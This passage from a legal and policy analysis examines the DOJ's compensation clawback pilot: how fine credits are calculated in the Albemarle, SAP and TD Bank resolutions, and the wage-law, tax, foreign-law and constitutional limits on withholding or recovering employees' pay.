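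Consistent penalties can differ in size, because the guidance also calls for penalties in proportion to the violation. A manager who organized a fraud should lose more than a clerk who processed the paperwork. The company should record its reasons when it decides each case, because reasons written only after prosecutors notice a pattern will look like excuses.

Prosecutors look closely at how companies treat executives who leave after a violation. They ask how open the company was with employees about the terms of the departure, and whether it gave the real reasons for discipline. A company would have a weak record if it dismissed three salespeople for bribery and, in the same month, thanked their director for her service and paid her full severance. Employees who knew what happened would conclude that the company protects senior people. A company may have legal reasons to keep details private,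 but prosecutors also check whether it has used those reasons as a pretext to avoid scrutiny.

Prosecutors also ask whether, among employees who took part in misconduct, the company treats those who reported it internally differently from those who stayed silent. If both lose their whole bonus, a participant has less reason to come forward.

Consistency also depends on which cases the company finds. Prosecutors compare the share of reports that investigators confirm across states, countries or departments, and ask how long investigations take. Suppose one country's office has 2,000 employees and has received no reports in three years. Its staff may be unusually honest, or they may be afraid to use the hotline. The company would need to find out which, for example by surveying them, before presenting the office's clean disciplinary record as a success.

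### How the answers affect the charge and the fine

Prosecutors use their assessment of the whole compliance program to decide the form of the resolution, the size of any fine, and the compliance obligations in the agreement. Pay is one part of that assessment. Pay alone is unlikely to determine whether a company receives a deferred prosecution agreement or has to plead guilty, but it can support or undermine the company's other claims. For example, a company that blames one dishonest salesperson will struggle to persuade prosecutors if its records show that nobody on her team could meet the quota honestly.

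A company's handling of pay affects its fine mainly through the discount for cooperation and remediation. The Criminal Division confirmed in its midterm report that it considers withheld and recovered pay when it sets this discount, separately from the fine credit. It cited SAP's withholding of pay as one reason for the company's 40 percent reduction.

Under the March 2026 enforcement policy, companies that qualify for neither a declination nor the standard non-prosecution agreement can receive up to 50 percent off their fine if they cooperate and remediate, according to Venable. In the earlier example, the fine range started at $140 million. If a good record on pay helped raise the discount from 30 to 35 percent, the company would save another $7 million.

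The answers can also affect whether the company has to accept a monitor, an outsider who checks its compliance program during the agreement. Prosecutors consider whether the company has both made and tested improvements to the program. Most bonus plans run for a year, so a company needs at least one full cycle before it can show whom a new plan rewarded and penalized. A company that adopts a plan a month before settling can show prosecutors only the plan's written terms.

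None of the questions is a legal requirement. The Department describes them as "neither a checklist nor a formula", and prosecutors can skip those that do not fit the case. They also consider the company's size, industry and circumstances. A firm with 30 employees and no compensation committee or deferred pay could still satisfy prosecutors by showing that its owner refused a bonus to a salesperson who broke the rules. The crime itself does not prove that the compliance program was ineffective, since the Department accepts that no program can prevent every offense.

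The guidance comes from the Criminal Division, but other offices may handle a case. For example, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California announced the Wells Fargo settlement. All federal prosecutors consider the quality of a compliance program, so a company under investigation by another office should still expect questions about its pay plans, though the questions may differ.

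## Calculating the fine reduction for withheld or recovered pay

Prosecutors use their judgment to set the discount for cooperation and remediation. The pilot's fine credit was more mechanical, because each dollar of pay that a company withheld or recovered from a wrongdoer reduced its fine by a dollar. The pilot has probably expired, but its method is still the only published one that a company seeking a similar credit could propose. Three companies are known to have received the credit, and their agreements show how the Criminal Division calculated it.

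### What a company had to do

Under the Department of Justice's pilot memorandum, a company had to meet four conditions:

- It fully cooperated with the investigation.
- It remediated in a timely and appropriate way.
- It had a program for recovering pay from wrongdoers and culpable supervisors.
- It had begun, in good faith, to recover the pay before it settled.

A company that waited until after signing the resolution to seek pay back from its employees would not meet the last condition. The memorandum does not specify how much progress the company must have made by then, but a written demand for repayment or a freeze on a bonus would presumably be enough.

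The Division alone decided whether a company had acted in good faith. Its example of bad faith was a company that pursued only whistleblowers, or only people it suspected of helping the government. Without the good-faith requirement, a company could have earned a lower fine by retaliating against witnesses.

Prosecutors do not seem to have applied the first condition strictly. TD Bank received the credit even though its plea agreement describes its cooperation and remediation as "partial". The bank had failed to tell prosecutors about a well-known gap in its transaction monitoring.

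Martin Weinstein and Emily Wells, lawyers at the firm Cadwalader, criticized the credit in *Clawing Back the DOJ's Compensation Clawback Pilot Program* (2024), describing any reduction as within prosecutors' sole discretion. The memorandum limits that discretion for the main credit, which prosecutors "shall" grant once a company meets the conditions. They "may" grant the smaller credit for failed attempts. But the conditions leave so much to prosecutors' judgment that a company could not count on either credit.

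The credit reduced only the fine. A company still had to pay any restitution to victims and give up its profits from the crime.

### Whose pay counted

The credit covered pay from employees who took part in the wrongdoing and from culpable supervisors, but not from managers who were only careless. Suppose a company withholds $1 million, including $300,000 from managers who were careless but knew nothing of the crime. The company may have good reason to penalize those managers, but its credit under the memorandum is $700,000.

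Weinstein and Wells objected that the Division never explained how certain a company must be of someone's guilt, whether negligence is enough, or who should decide. The agreements with Albemarle and SAP resolve part of this by crediting bonuses withheld from employees who "engaged in suspected wrongdoing", so the companies did not have to wait for a conviction. But the agreements do not specify who inside a company should make the finding. This gap matters because the credit gives a company a financial reason to conclude that an employee was guilty.

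TD Bank's agreement uses looser wording. It refers to bonuses withheld or clawed back "as a result of the misconduct" and does not repeat the test for supervisors. *Principal Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks Announcing TD* lists the chief executive's bonus among those the bank had cut. Under this wording, the credit is not by itself a finding that any particular executive knew about the crimes.

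### From the fine to the final payment

Pay that a company had already withheld or recovered reduced its fine immediately. If the company was still pursuing pay when it resolved its case, it subtracted the amount it was seeking from its first payment. At the end of the agreement's term, it settled any difference between that amount and what it had recovered.

Suppose the fine is $50 million and the company is seeking $4 million from its employees:

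1. At signing, the company pays $46 million.
2. During the term, it recovers $2.5 million.
3. At the end of the term, it owes the remaining $1.5 million.

The company pays a fine of $47.5 million and keeps the $2.5 million it recovered. Before legal costs, it is $5 million better off than if it had paid the full fine and not tried to recover any pay. The U.S. Department of Justice's midterm report on the pilot, *Corporate Enforcement Note*, calls this a "double savings".

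The company can also use the $4 million until the term ends, and the memorandum does not mention interest. At 5 percent a year, holding $4 million for three years is worth about $600,000, even if the company recovers nothing and pays the full amount at the end. This gives companies a reason to exaggerate how much they expect to recover, and the good-faith condition is the main protection against that.

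Prosecutors subtracted the pay credit after applying the percentage discount, which made the credit worth more. Albemarle's $763,453 credit reduced its payment by the full amount. If prosecutors had subtracted it before applying the company's 45 percent discount, it would have saved the company only about $420,000.

### Two readings of the 25 percent

A company that tried in good faith to recover pay but failed to do so before the term ended could still receive up to 25 percent of the full credit. Under the memorandum, this partial credit might be justified if, for example, the company spent heavily on litigation or was very likely to recover the money shortly after the term ended.

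It is unclear which amount prosecutors should multiply by 25 percent when a company recovers only part of the money it seeks. Weinstein and Wells use the shortfall. In their example, a company seeks $100,000 and recovers $20,000. They take 25 percent off the missing $80,000, so the company still owes at least $60,000. The same method applied to the $50 million fine takes $375,000 off the missing $1.5 million, so the company owes $1.125 million.

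The memorandum's wording supports a more generous calculation. It describes the credit as a percentage of the amount "the company attempted to clawback", which is the whole $4 million. A quarter of that is $1 million, so the company owes only $0.5 million.

But the memorandum's formula seems to be written for a company that recovered nothing. It reduces the amount subtracted at signing by the 25 percent credit, without also subtracting the pay the company did recover. The Division cannot have intended the literal result, which is that the company would pay $3 million, twice what it would owe with no credit for the failed attempt.

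The U.S. Department of Justice's midterm report is unclear about whether the credit of up to 25 percent applies to all the compensation a company tried to recoup or only to the part it failed to recover. One passage applies the credit to compensation the company "unsuccessfully attempts to recoup", which suggests only the shortfall. Another applies it to the compensation companies "sought to recoup", which suggests the whole sum.

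This table shows what the company would owe at the end of the term if it sought $4 million and prosecutors granted the full 25 percent:

| Pay recovered | No credit for the failed part | 25% of the shortfall | 25% of the whole sum sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| $2.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.125 million | $0.5 million |
| $3.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.375 million | $0 |
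| $4 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the whole-sum method, once the company has recovered $3 million, its 25 percent credit covers the remaining $1 million, so recovering that last $1 million would not lower its fine any further. If prosecutors instead apply the 25 percent to the shortfall, every extra dollar recovered still reduces the final payment by 75 cents. The shortfall method suits the program's purpose better, although the memorandum's wording favors the company.

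No known case has tested either method. A company negotiating such a credit should ask prosecutors to include the formula and a worked example in the agreement.

### When pursuing pay is worth the cost

A company deciding whether to sue an employee can compare the expected benefit with its legal costs. Let C be the pay it seeks, p the chance of recovering all of it, and L the legal costs, which the company pays whether it wins or loses.

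If the company wins, it receives C from the employee and saves C on its fine, a benefit of 2C. If it loses after a good-faith attempt, it saves up to 0.25C. Weighting each result by its probability, the lawsuit pays if:

2pC + 0.25(1 − p)C > L

This assumes that prosecutors grant the full 25 percent. Both readings of that credit produce the same result here, because a company that recovers nothing has a shortfall equal to the whole sum.

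A company might have a $4 million claim with an even chance of success and legal costs of $1 million. Its expected benefit is $4 million from winning plus $0.5 million from losing, so it gains $3.5 million on average after legal costs. The credit increases the profit but probably does not change whether the company pursues the claim, because without the credit it could still expect to recover $2 million for $1 million in costs.

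A company can lose money by pursuing a small claim. The sales manager in the earlier example had already received $100,000 in cash and vested shares. If suing her costs $150,000 and the chance of success is again one half, the expected benefit is $112,500, which is $37,500 less than the cost. The company would need at least a 71 percent chance of winning to break even.

The credit matters most for lawsuits whose costs fall between these cases. For the $100,000 claim with even odds, a lawsuit without any fine credit is worthwhile only if it costs less than $50,000. With the credit, the limit rises to $112,500, or to $100,000 if prosecutors refuse the 25 percent for a failed attempt. The program could therefore lead companies to bring moderately expensive lawsuits that they would otherwise not bring.

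Withholding pay is usually a much better prospect than recovering it. The company had not yet paid the sales manager another $80,000 of her compensation. If it lawfully cancelled that payment, it would save the $80,000 and up to $80,000 more on its fine, perhaps without going to court. But she could sue for the money, and the company would then have to pay to defend its decision.

The formula leaves out some costs of pursuing clawbacks. Weinstein and Wells point out that companies often remove wrongdoers quickly by paying severance in return for a promise not to sue. An employee who learns that the company also wants her past bonuses is less likely to sign. The company may then have to keep her on while it investigates, or dismiss her and face a lawsuit. Wage laws and the terms of her contract can also make the company less likely to recover the money.

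Taxes change the result slightly. Albemarle and SAP agreed not to seek a tax deduction for their penalties, so each dollar off the fine was worth a full dollar to them. Recovered pay generally adds to a company's taxable income. At the 21 percent federal rate, $100,000 recovered from an employee leaves the company with about $79,000 after tax.

### Albemarle

Albemarle signed the first agreement to include the credit in September 2023. It had taken part in a scheme to pay bribes for business in Vietnam, Indonesia and India. The non-prosecution agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Albemarle Corporation* (2023), gave the company a credit of $763,453 for bonuses it had withheld, on top of its 45 percent discount. Albemarle paid a penalty of $98,236,547.

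Adding the credit back gives exactly $99 million, which is 55 percent of $180 million. Each percentage point of the discount was therefore worth $1.8 million, more than twice the pay credit.

Albemarle dismissed eleven employees and withheld bonuses from sixteen. If the credit covered all sixteen, they lost an average of about $48,000 each. That would be a serious loss for most employees, though the total barely reduced the fine.

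The pilot may not have influenced these decisions. Albemarle withheld the bonuses during an internal investigation that was already under way in 2017. The agreement does not give dates for the withholding, so some or all of it may have come before the Division created the credit in 2023.

### SAP

SAP settled in January 2024 over bribes to officials in South Africa and Indonesia. It received a credit of $109,141, according to both the agreement and the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *SAP to Pay Over $220M to Resolve Foreign Bribery Investigations*.

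The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with SAP (2024) sets out the whole calculation. The fine range was $180 million to $360 million. Because of SAP's earlier violations, prosecutors started a tenth of the way up the range, at $198 million, and took off 40 percent, which left $118.8 million. They then credited up to $55.1 million for penalties SAP would pay in South Africa, leaving $63.7 million due to the United States. The pay credit reduced this to $63,590,859.

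The agreement describes SAP's legal defense of the withholding as "substantial litigation". Winning could save the company at most $218,282, counting both the bonuses and the equal fine credit. The cost of the litigation is unconfirmed but could easily have exceeded that amount. Weinstein and Wells's complaint that the credit does not account for legal costs fits this case well.

Under SAP's payment terms, the company would have to pay the United States any part of the penalty that the South African authorities returned to it. The terms have no equivalent rule for a bonus that an employee later wins back in court.

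### TD Bank

TD Bank's is the only known case in which a company received credit for pay it had not yet withheld when it settled. In October 2024, the bank and its US parent company pleaded guilty to crimes connected with failures in their controls against money laundering. The parent's plea agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), contains the credit.

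Prosecutors did not start from the sentencing guidelines range, which was only $300 million to $600 million. They used the legal maximum of $500,000 for each day of the violation, from January 2014 to October 2023, and added the bank's profit of $723,098:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1,795,723,098 |
| After a 20 percent discount | $1,436,578,478 |
| After a credit of $2,065,000 for pay already withheld | $1,434,513,478 |
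| After subtracting the bank's separate $500,000 fine | $1,434,013,478 |
| Payment due after sentencing, with $5.5 million deferred | $1,428,513,478 |

Because this was a guilty plea, the credit also needed a judge's approval. The agreement would not have bound either side if the court had rejected any part of it. Judge Esther Salas accepted the agreement on 7 November 2024. She had never rejected one of this type since becoming a judge in 2011, according to the New Jersey federal court's transcript, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024).

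The bank had until 31 January 2025 to withhold or recover more pay, although its plea agreement runs for at least five years. Prosecutors therefore settled the fine reduction within four months, rather than waiting until the end of the term, as the memorandum provides.

The bank then withheld nearly $20 million more from executives and employees, according to a court filing reported in *TD Bank withheld $20 million from executives, employees in US money laundering* (Rubenfeld, 2025). Because this exceeded the $5.5 million it had deferred, the bank owed nothing further. Its total pay credit was $7,565,000.

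Almost $14.5 million of the additional withholding earned no credit because the agreement had capped the credit at $5.5 million. Because its forecast was too low, the bank lost credit that the memorandum's dollar-for-dollar rule might have allowed. Some of the extra money may have come from people whose pay did not qualify, however, so the full amount might not have counted anyway. If the forecast had been too high, the bank would have owed the difference in January.

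TD's Canadian parent cut the variable pay of 41 executives by a total of C$30 million (roughly US$21 million at the time), according to BNN Bloomberg's *TD Cuts Top US Executives Bonus in Wake of Laundering Scandal* (2025). It is unconfirmed how much of this reduction overlaps with the amounts the bank reported to the court.

Counting only the pay that a company withholds can miss awards that replace it. Leo Salom, the head of TD's US division, saw his variable pay fall by 35 percent in 2024, and his total pay fell from $4.6 million to $3.5 million. The board then approved a special $2 million share award for him, which depends on progress in repairing the bank's money-laundering controls. Such an award may be sensible, and it is unconfirmed whether his pay cut counted toward the credit. But the memorandum has no rule about replacement awards, so a company could in principle earn a credit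 for cancelling a bonus and later give the same person something of similar value.

### Whether any company has received the credit since

Only three credits are known as of early December 2026. This is weak evidence that there are no others, because a small credit may appear only in the paragraph of an agreement that calculates the fine.

The Criminal Division's Fraud Section reached resolutions with 12 companies in 2025, involving $553.2 million in US criminal payments, according to Tonolli. The clawback pilot was in force all year, so the division had many opportunities to grant a pay credit, but it is unconfirmed whether any of those agreements contain one.

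The same is true of the agricultural company's July 2026 bribery agreement. A credit there would be especially informative because it would show that prosecutors were still willing to grant one after the pilot's three years.

### Whether the credit is too small to matter

Weinstein and Wells argued that the credit is too small to influence directors and managers. They compared Albemarle's $763,453 with the roughly $218 million it paid to the Department of Justice and the SEC, and put the credit at less than half a percent. Comparing it only with the criminal fine is fairer, since the credit never applied to the other payments. The result is still small in all three cases:

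| | Albemarle | SAP | TD Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine before the pay credit | $99 million | $118.8 million | $1,436.6 million |
| Pay credit | $763,453 | $109,141 | $7,565,000 |
| Credit as a share of that fine | 0.77% | 0.09% | 0.53% |
| Value of one percentage point of the discount | $1.8 million | $1.98 million | $17.96 million |

The credits total about $8.4 million, or half a percent of the combined fines. Pohlmann & Company's *Cooperation pays off* nonetheless presented SAP's case as an example of how companies can benefit from the pilot.

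The U.S. Department of Justice's best answer is that withheld pay can also raise the percentage discount. Albemarle's agreement counts the withheld bonuses twice, as one of the remedial steps that helped earn the 45 percent discount and as the basis for the separate credit.

The effect on the discount could be worth far more than the credit. If withholding bonuses added one percentage point to SAP's discount, it saved the company $1.98 million, about 18 times its pay credit. A larger discount could also justify the $100,000 lawsuit against the sales manager. With a fine range starting at $140 million, as in the earlier example, an extra 0.03 percentage points would more than cover the lawsuit's expected loss of $37,500.

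Prosecutors have not published how much of any discount they gave for withheld or recovered pay. Albemarle's discount, for example, also reflected its decision to report its bribery, its cooperation and its replacement of sales agents. Prosecutors are unlikely to measure the effect of pay precisely. The three companies received discounts of 45, 40 and 20 percent, all multiples of five. If prosecutors think in steps of five points, one modest clawback will usually make no difference, but it will occasionally help move a company up a whole step.

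The Department's answer also weakens the case for a separate credit. Before the pilot began, prosecutors could already use the percentage discount to reward companies for withholding pay, and they still can. If most of the benefit comes from the discount, companies lose little when the dollar-for-dollar credit ends.

Comparing the credit with the fine also overlooks the decision the credit was most likely to affect, which is whether a board pursues an individual manager. The board will weigh the possible savings against the legal bill, and a credit equal to the manager's whole bonus can change its decision. The three known cases offer little evidence that the credit had this effect. All three companies withheld pay they had not yet delivered, which was cheaper than pursuing recovery even without a credit, and none recovered a bonus it had already paid.

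At TD Bank's sentencing, a prosecutor told the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey that the law required the fine to go into the Crime Victims Fund, which pays for victim assistance programs across the country. The $7.6 million credit therefore left more money with the bank's shareholders and less for that fund.

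## Withholding, cancelling and recovering pay within the law

Before the pilot began, experts told the Criminal Division that withholding pay is simpler than recovering it, and companies described clawbacks as difficult and slow. The U.S. Department of Justice's midterm report gives no figures for the difference. Withholding is simpler because the company keeps the money while the employee decides whether to sue. To recover money it has already paid, the company has to sue the employee, prove its case and collect money the employee may have spent.

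Withholding pay can also lead to litigation, as it did for SAP. Any method a company uses needs a legal basis in the contract or pay plan and must comply with the wage laws where the employee works.

### Freezing a pending bonus

The company in the earlier example discovers its sales manager's bribe in June 2026, before it has decided her bonus for that year. If the plan leaves bonuses to the company's discretion, it can postpone the decision while it investigates. It needs little proof to do so, because she can still receive the bonus later.

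Albemarle's procedure was to freeze future bonuses for people suspected of misconduct, people who directly oversaw the wrongdoers, and people who knew of red flags but failed to prevent the misconduct. This group was wider than the culpable supervisors covered by the pilot, since someone who directly oversaw a wrongdoer might have known nothing. The freeze let Albemarle withhold the bonuses instead of having to claw them back.

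An employee whose bonus is withheld will usually argue that it was never discretionary. If her offer letter promises 2 percent of her sales, she has a contract claim once she makes the sales. The plan should therefore let the company delay payment during an investigation, even when a formula sets the bonus. A delay costs little in cash, but a long one can drive away people who turn out to be innocent, so the company should set a deadline for deciding each case.

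### Cancelling unvested shares and reducing deferred pay

The sales manager has 2,000 unvested shares, and 1,000 of them, worth $20,000, vest in January 2027. If the investigation is still running then, those shares become hers automatically unless the award terms let the company suspend vesting.

To cancel the shares, the company needs a term that makes misconduct a ground for forfeiture. Many plans achieve this indirectly, because unvested shares lapse when employment ends. That works only if the company dismisses her, and it may fail for retiring executives whose shares continue to vest after they leave.

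She will probably argue that her conduct doesn't meet the plan's definition of misconduct. If the plan requires willful conduct that harmed the company, she can say that a bribe that won a contract helped it. A definition that covers any serious breach of the law or the company's code of conduct avoids this argument. If the share price has risen to $50, the amount at stake could grow from $40,000 to $100,000, depending on the date the court uses to value the shares.

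Her $40,000 deferred bonus is harder to cancel because the company awarded it for work she did in 2024. She will argue that she earned it then and that the company only delayed payment. The company has a much better case if it made payment conditional from the start on no misconduct coming to light before March 2028, because she has not met that condition. If it adds the condition after discovering the bribe, it is trying to take away pay it has already promised.

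Global Compliance News, a site where Baker McKenzie lawyers publish, advised companies to write the right to claw back pay into employment agreements, offer letters, severance agreements, and bonus and equity plans. Achilles, Iley and colleagues warned employers in *The DOJ's Newest Pilot Program on Compensation and Clawbacks* that they could not take full advantage of the pilot without such terms.

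### Suing for pay already delivered

The $60,000 cash bonus and the 2,000 vested shares already belong to the manager. If she refuses to return them, the company has to sue, usually for breach of a signed promise to repay. The promise should specify what she owes if she has sold the shares, because she might have sold them for $52,000 and they are now worth $40,000.

Besides relying on wage law, she may argue that her bosses knew about the bribe and approved it. Even if this defense fails, the evidence for it could persuade prosecutors that senior managers took part. The company would also have to pay legal fees and might have to disclose records from its internal investigation.

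A company with no repayment clause may still be able to recover pay. Under New York's "faithless servant" doctrine, a disloyal employee can forfeit pay received during the period of disloyalty. In *Morgan Stanley v. Skowron* (2013), a federal court ordered a former hedge fund manager who had pleaded guilty in an insider-trading case to return about $31 million to the bank.

The doctrine is awkward to apply to corporate crime. The company is criminally liable because its employee acted at least partly for its benefit, and she can cite that same fact to argue that she was not disloyal. The company would reply that she broke its rules, hid the bribe and exposed it to prosecution.

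### When pay becomes an earned wage in California and New York

Under most state wage laws, earned pay belongs to the employee, and the employer generally cannot take it back. According to Global Compliance News, employers have more latitude with bonuses, commissions and equity, because they can argue that an employee who failed to meet a condition never earned them. An employer that wrongly withholds or takes back pay may face a claim from the employee.

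California law defines wages to include all amounts an employer pays for labor, so bonuses, commissions and shares can all count. Section 221 of the state's Labor Code forbids an employer to take back wages it has already paid.

The state's supreme court upheld the forfeiture of unvested shares in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009). A stockbroker had agreed to take part of his pay in restricted shares, which he would lose if he resigned before they vested. He resigned early, and the court held that he had not earned the shares because he had not met the condition. The same reasoning should let the company cancel the sales manager's unvested shares if her award makes them depend on lawful conduct.

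Her cash bonus would be much harder to recover. The company would have to show that it paid the $60,000 as an advance, which she would earn only if no misconduct came to light for a fixed period. California courts have let employers recover advances on commissions when the customer later cancelled the sale. That reasoning fits a misconduct condition less well, because misconduct is often disputed, while a cancelled sale is easy to establish. The California Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on such a condition.

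Deducting the money from her last paycheck is also risky for a company in California. Employers must pay dismissed workers all earned wages immediately, and one that willfully fails to do so owes a penalty of up to 30 days' wages, or about $17,300 on a salary of $150,000. An employer that disputes the wages in good faith can avoid the penalty.

Another California law restricts contracts signed since January 2026 that require workers to repay their employer because their job has ended. A clause that requires repayment after a finding of misconduct therefore seems safer than one that requires it after dismissal. A company based elsewhere cannot easily avoid these rules by choosing another state's law, because an employee who mainly lives and works in California can usually reject that choice unless her own lawyer negotiated the contract.

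New York's definition of wages excludes more bonuses. Its highest court held in *Truelove v. Northeast Capital* (2000) that a discretionary bonus based on the firm's overall results was not a wage. In *Ryan v. Kellogg Partners* (2012), the same court treated a guaranteed $175,000 bonus as a wage because the employee had already earned it through his own work. The sales manager's bonus would probably count as a wage if it was a fixed percentage of her own sales, but probably not if it was a share of a company-wide pool that the directors divide as they see fit.

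Section 193 of New York's Labor Law lets employers make deductions from wages only for a short list of purposes, and recovering a wrongdoer's bonus is not one of them. An employer that wrongly withholds wages usually owes those wages plus an equal amount in damages, unless it proves that it acted in good faith. If the manager's $40,000 deferred bonus was a wage and the company wrongly cancelled it, the company could owe $80,000 plus interest and her legal fees.

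### Employees outside the United States

Clawbacks may be illegal in France and Germany outside certain industries, according to Weinstein and Wells. Banking is the main exception, because European Union rules require large banks to be able to recover bonuses from senior staff and risk-takers.

French law forbids employers to discipline employees with fines or other financial penalties. German courts strike down standard contract terms that treat employees unfairly. In March 2025, Germany's Federal Labor Court ruled that an employee's resignation did not entitle the company to cancel his vested virtual options (rights to a cash payment linked to the share price). The court treated the options as payment for work he had already done. A court might uphold a clause that cancels such options for serious misconduct, but a company could not be sure of that.

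Before the pilot, global companies told the Criminal Division that they worried about applying one standard to their American staff and another to everyone else. If a manager in Texas and a manager in Paris arrange a bribe together, the American may lose her bonus while her French colleague keeps his. The company could still dismiss him, or refuse him a discretionary bonus for a reason French law allows. It should record why it treated the two managers differently.

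The Department of Justice's pilot memorandum tells prosecutors to consider foreign law when they draft compliance criteria, but it has no such instruction for the fine credit. A company that could not lawfully pursue the Paris manager's bonus would therefore earn no credit for it. The partial credit for good-faith attempts that fail would help little, because a company can hardly act in good faith when it knows its claim is illegal.

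### Tax on money the employee returns

Suppose the sales manager paid 35 percent tax on her $60,000 cash bonus and kept $39,000. If the company demands the full $60,000, she has to repay $21,000 more than she kept. If she repays more than $3,000 in a later year, section 1341 of the federal tax code normally lets her either deduct the repayment from that year's income or claim a credit for the extra tax she paid when she received the bonus.

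This relief is available only if she appeared to have a right to the money when she received it. Courts have denied it to people who obtained income by fraud, and the Internal Revenue Service could argue that it should also be denied for a bonus earned through a bribe. She may therefore fight harder over the $60,000 than she would over $39,000.

The contract should specify whether the employee must repay the pre-tax or after-tax amount. Asking for the after-tax amount may make a settlement easier, but the company would recover less and, under the pilot, earn a smaller credit. This problem does not normally arise with a withheld bonus, because the employee has not yet paid income tax on it.

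### Removing a wrongdoer before settling her pay

When a departing employee signs a release (a promise not to sue) in return for severance, the company may sign one too. That may give up its right to recover her past pay, perhaps before it learns of misconduct such as bribery. A company can protect itself by excluding clawback claims from its own release and by making the severance itself repayable if misconduct comes to light.

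Weinstein and Wells objected that an employee who faces a clawback is less likely to leave by agreement. They pointed out that the federal sentencing guidelines expect companies to make reasonable efforts to keep known offenders out of positions of substantial authority. They added that in many other countries, an employer that wants to dismiss someone for cause must do so within a short period, such as 30 days, which is often too little time to establish what happened. An employee dismissed on weak evidence may win the job back.

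In the United States, a company can usually solve this problem by separating the two decisions. The guidelines concern the employee's authority, so the company can suspend her the day it discovers the bribe and keep paying her salary while it investigates. It can also withhold a conditional bonus without her consent, or dismiss her without severance and accept the risk that she will sue. The objection is stronger abroad, where a suspension may not stop the deadline for dismissal from running.

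### Who should decide, and on what proof

The pilot memorandum sets no standard of proof and names no decision-maker. Weinstein and Wells predicted that similar cases would therefore end differently.

The complaint that the memorandum sets no standard of fault is only partly right. The memorandum does set one for supervisors, for whom carelessness is not enough, but for the people who committed the misconduct it refers only to "wrongdoing".

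The best reply is that contracts and state courts already provide a standard. If the sales manager sues for her cancelled shares, a judge or arbitrator will normally decide whether she more likely than not did what the company alleges. A separate federal standard could conflict with the one in her contract. This reply is less convincing when the amount is small, because an employee who loses a $10,000 bonus may not be able to afford a lawsuit, and the company's finding is then final in practice.

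A company would be sensible to require more proof as the manager's loss becomes more permanent. Credible evidence, such as a suspicious payment she approved, is enough for a temporary freeze. Before cancelling her shares or deferred bonus, the company should show her the evidence, hear her answer and find that she probably committed the misconduct. Before suing to recover pay, it needs evidence it can use in court.

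Directors who had no part in the events should make the decision for executives, not the lawyers negotiating the company's fine, who have a reason to find fault. Global Compliance News warned that a company might blame the executives whose pay is easiest to recover. Suppose two executives were equally involved, but one has $2 million in unvested shares and the other has retired with all of his pay. The company should determine what each did before anyone calculates how much it could recover.

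### Protection for whistleblowers

The pilot's good-faith condition guards against clawbacks aimed only at whistleblowers, but it does not stop a company from penalizing a whistleblower who took part in the crime if the company treats the other participants the same way.

The protection also depends on prosecutors noticing that a company has singled someone out. The memorandum gives individuals no rights, so an employee who believes this happened to her has to rely on laws against retaliation. Someone outside the investigation could reduce the risk of retaliation by comparing the list of people who will lose pay with the list of those who made reports.

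### Whether government pressure can make a clawback unconstitutional

The US Constitution's due process requirements apply to the government, so a private employer can usually freeze a bonus without meeting them. But courts sometimes treat a private company's decision as state action, meaning an act of the government, if officials were sufficiently responsible for it.

That happened in *United States v. Stein*, which grew out of an investigation into tax shelters sold by the accounting firm KPMG. The firm had traditionally paid its employees' legal bills without limit. Under Justice Department policy at the time, prosecutors could count such payments against a company when deciding whether to charge it, and they raised the subject at their first meeting with KPMG's lawyers. KPMG then capped the fees at $400,000 a person, paid them only for people who cooperated, and stopped paying for anyone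 prosecutors charged.

In 2007 the trial judge dismissed the charges against 13 former KPMG partners and employees. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2008. It found that the government had pressured KPMG into changing its policy, which made the change state action, and had thereby violated the defendants' right to counsel.

An employee who lost her bonus under the pilot would have a weaker case than the defendants in *Stein*. KPMG feared an indictment that could destroy the firm, whereas the pilot offered an optional credit that came to less than 1 percent of the fine in each known case. *Stein* also concerned the right to a lawyer, while the employee would have to show that the government took her property without due process. She may have no property right in a bonus whose conditions she did not meet.

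Her case would become stronger if a prosecutor named her and pressed the company to cancel her pay. In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a federal judge found the government responsible for Deutsche Bank's interview of an employee because it had directed the bank's internal investigation so closely. Prosecutors can reduce the risk by asking about the company's policy and leaving decisions about individuals to the company.

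The Department changed its policy in August 2008, and prosecutors may no longer consider whether a company pays its employees' legal fees. A company that cancels an accused employee's bonus can therefore still pay for her lawyer without harming its own case, and doing so avoids the closest parallel with *Stein*. Even if she proved state action, she might not get her bonus back, because the court in *Stein* dismissed the criminal charges, which was a remedy against the prosecution.

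### Two federal clawbacks that do not require personal fault

Unlike the pilot, section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and Rule 10D-1, the SEC's Dodd-Frank clawback rule, can require executives to give up pay even if they did nothing wrong. Both depend on a restatement, a correction to published accounts.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley section 304 | SEC Rule 10D-1 | Compensation pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A restatement caused by misconduct | A restatement for any reason, including an honest mistake | A criminal case against the company |
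| Companies | Public companies | Companies listed on a US exchange | Any company that settles with the Criminal Division |
| People covered | Chief executive and finance chief | Current and former executive officers | Wrongdoers at any level and culpable supervisors |
| Personal fault | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Pay at risk | Bonuses, share-based pay and profits on share sales in the 12 months after the false accounts appeared | Excess incentive pay from the previous three fiscal years | Pay the company chooses to withhold or recover |
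| Who acts | The SEC | The company, which must recover the pay | The company, which may decide not to |

Section 304 requires misconduct, but not necessarily by the officer whose pay is recovered. A trial court had ruled that the SEC could recover pay only from officers who were personally involved in the misconduct. The appeals court reversed that ruling in *U.S. SEC v. Jensen* in 2016, in what SEC Actions' *SEC Position on SOX 304 Clawbacks Adopted by Ninth Circuit* calls the first federal appellate decision on the point. The SEC had already used the section this way. Posner's *SEC Succeeds in Faultless Clawback* describes a chief executive who agreed to return $2.8 million in bonuses and share profits, although the SEC had not charged him with the company's alleged accounting fraud.

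Rule 10D-1 covers minor corrections as well as material ones, as The National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) notes. The executives covered include the chief executive, the finance chief, the principal accounting officer and policy-making officers, according to the law firm Procopio. The rule applies only to pay tied to financial results, so it excludes salary and shares that vest solely with time.

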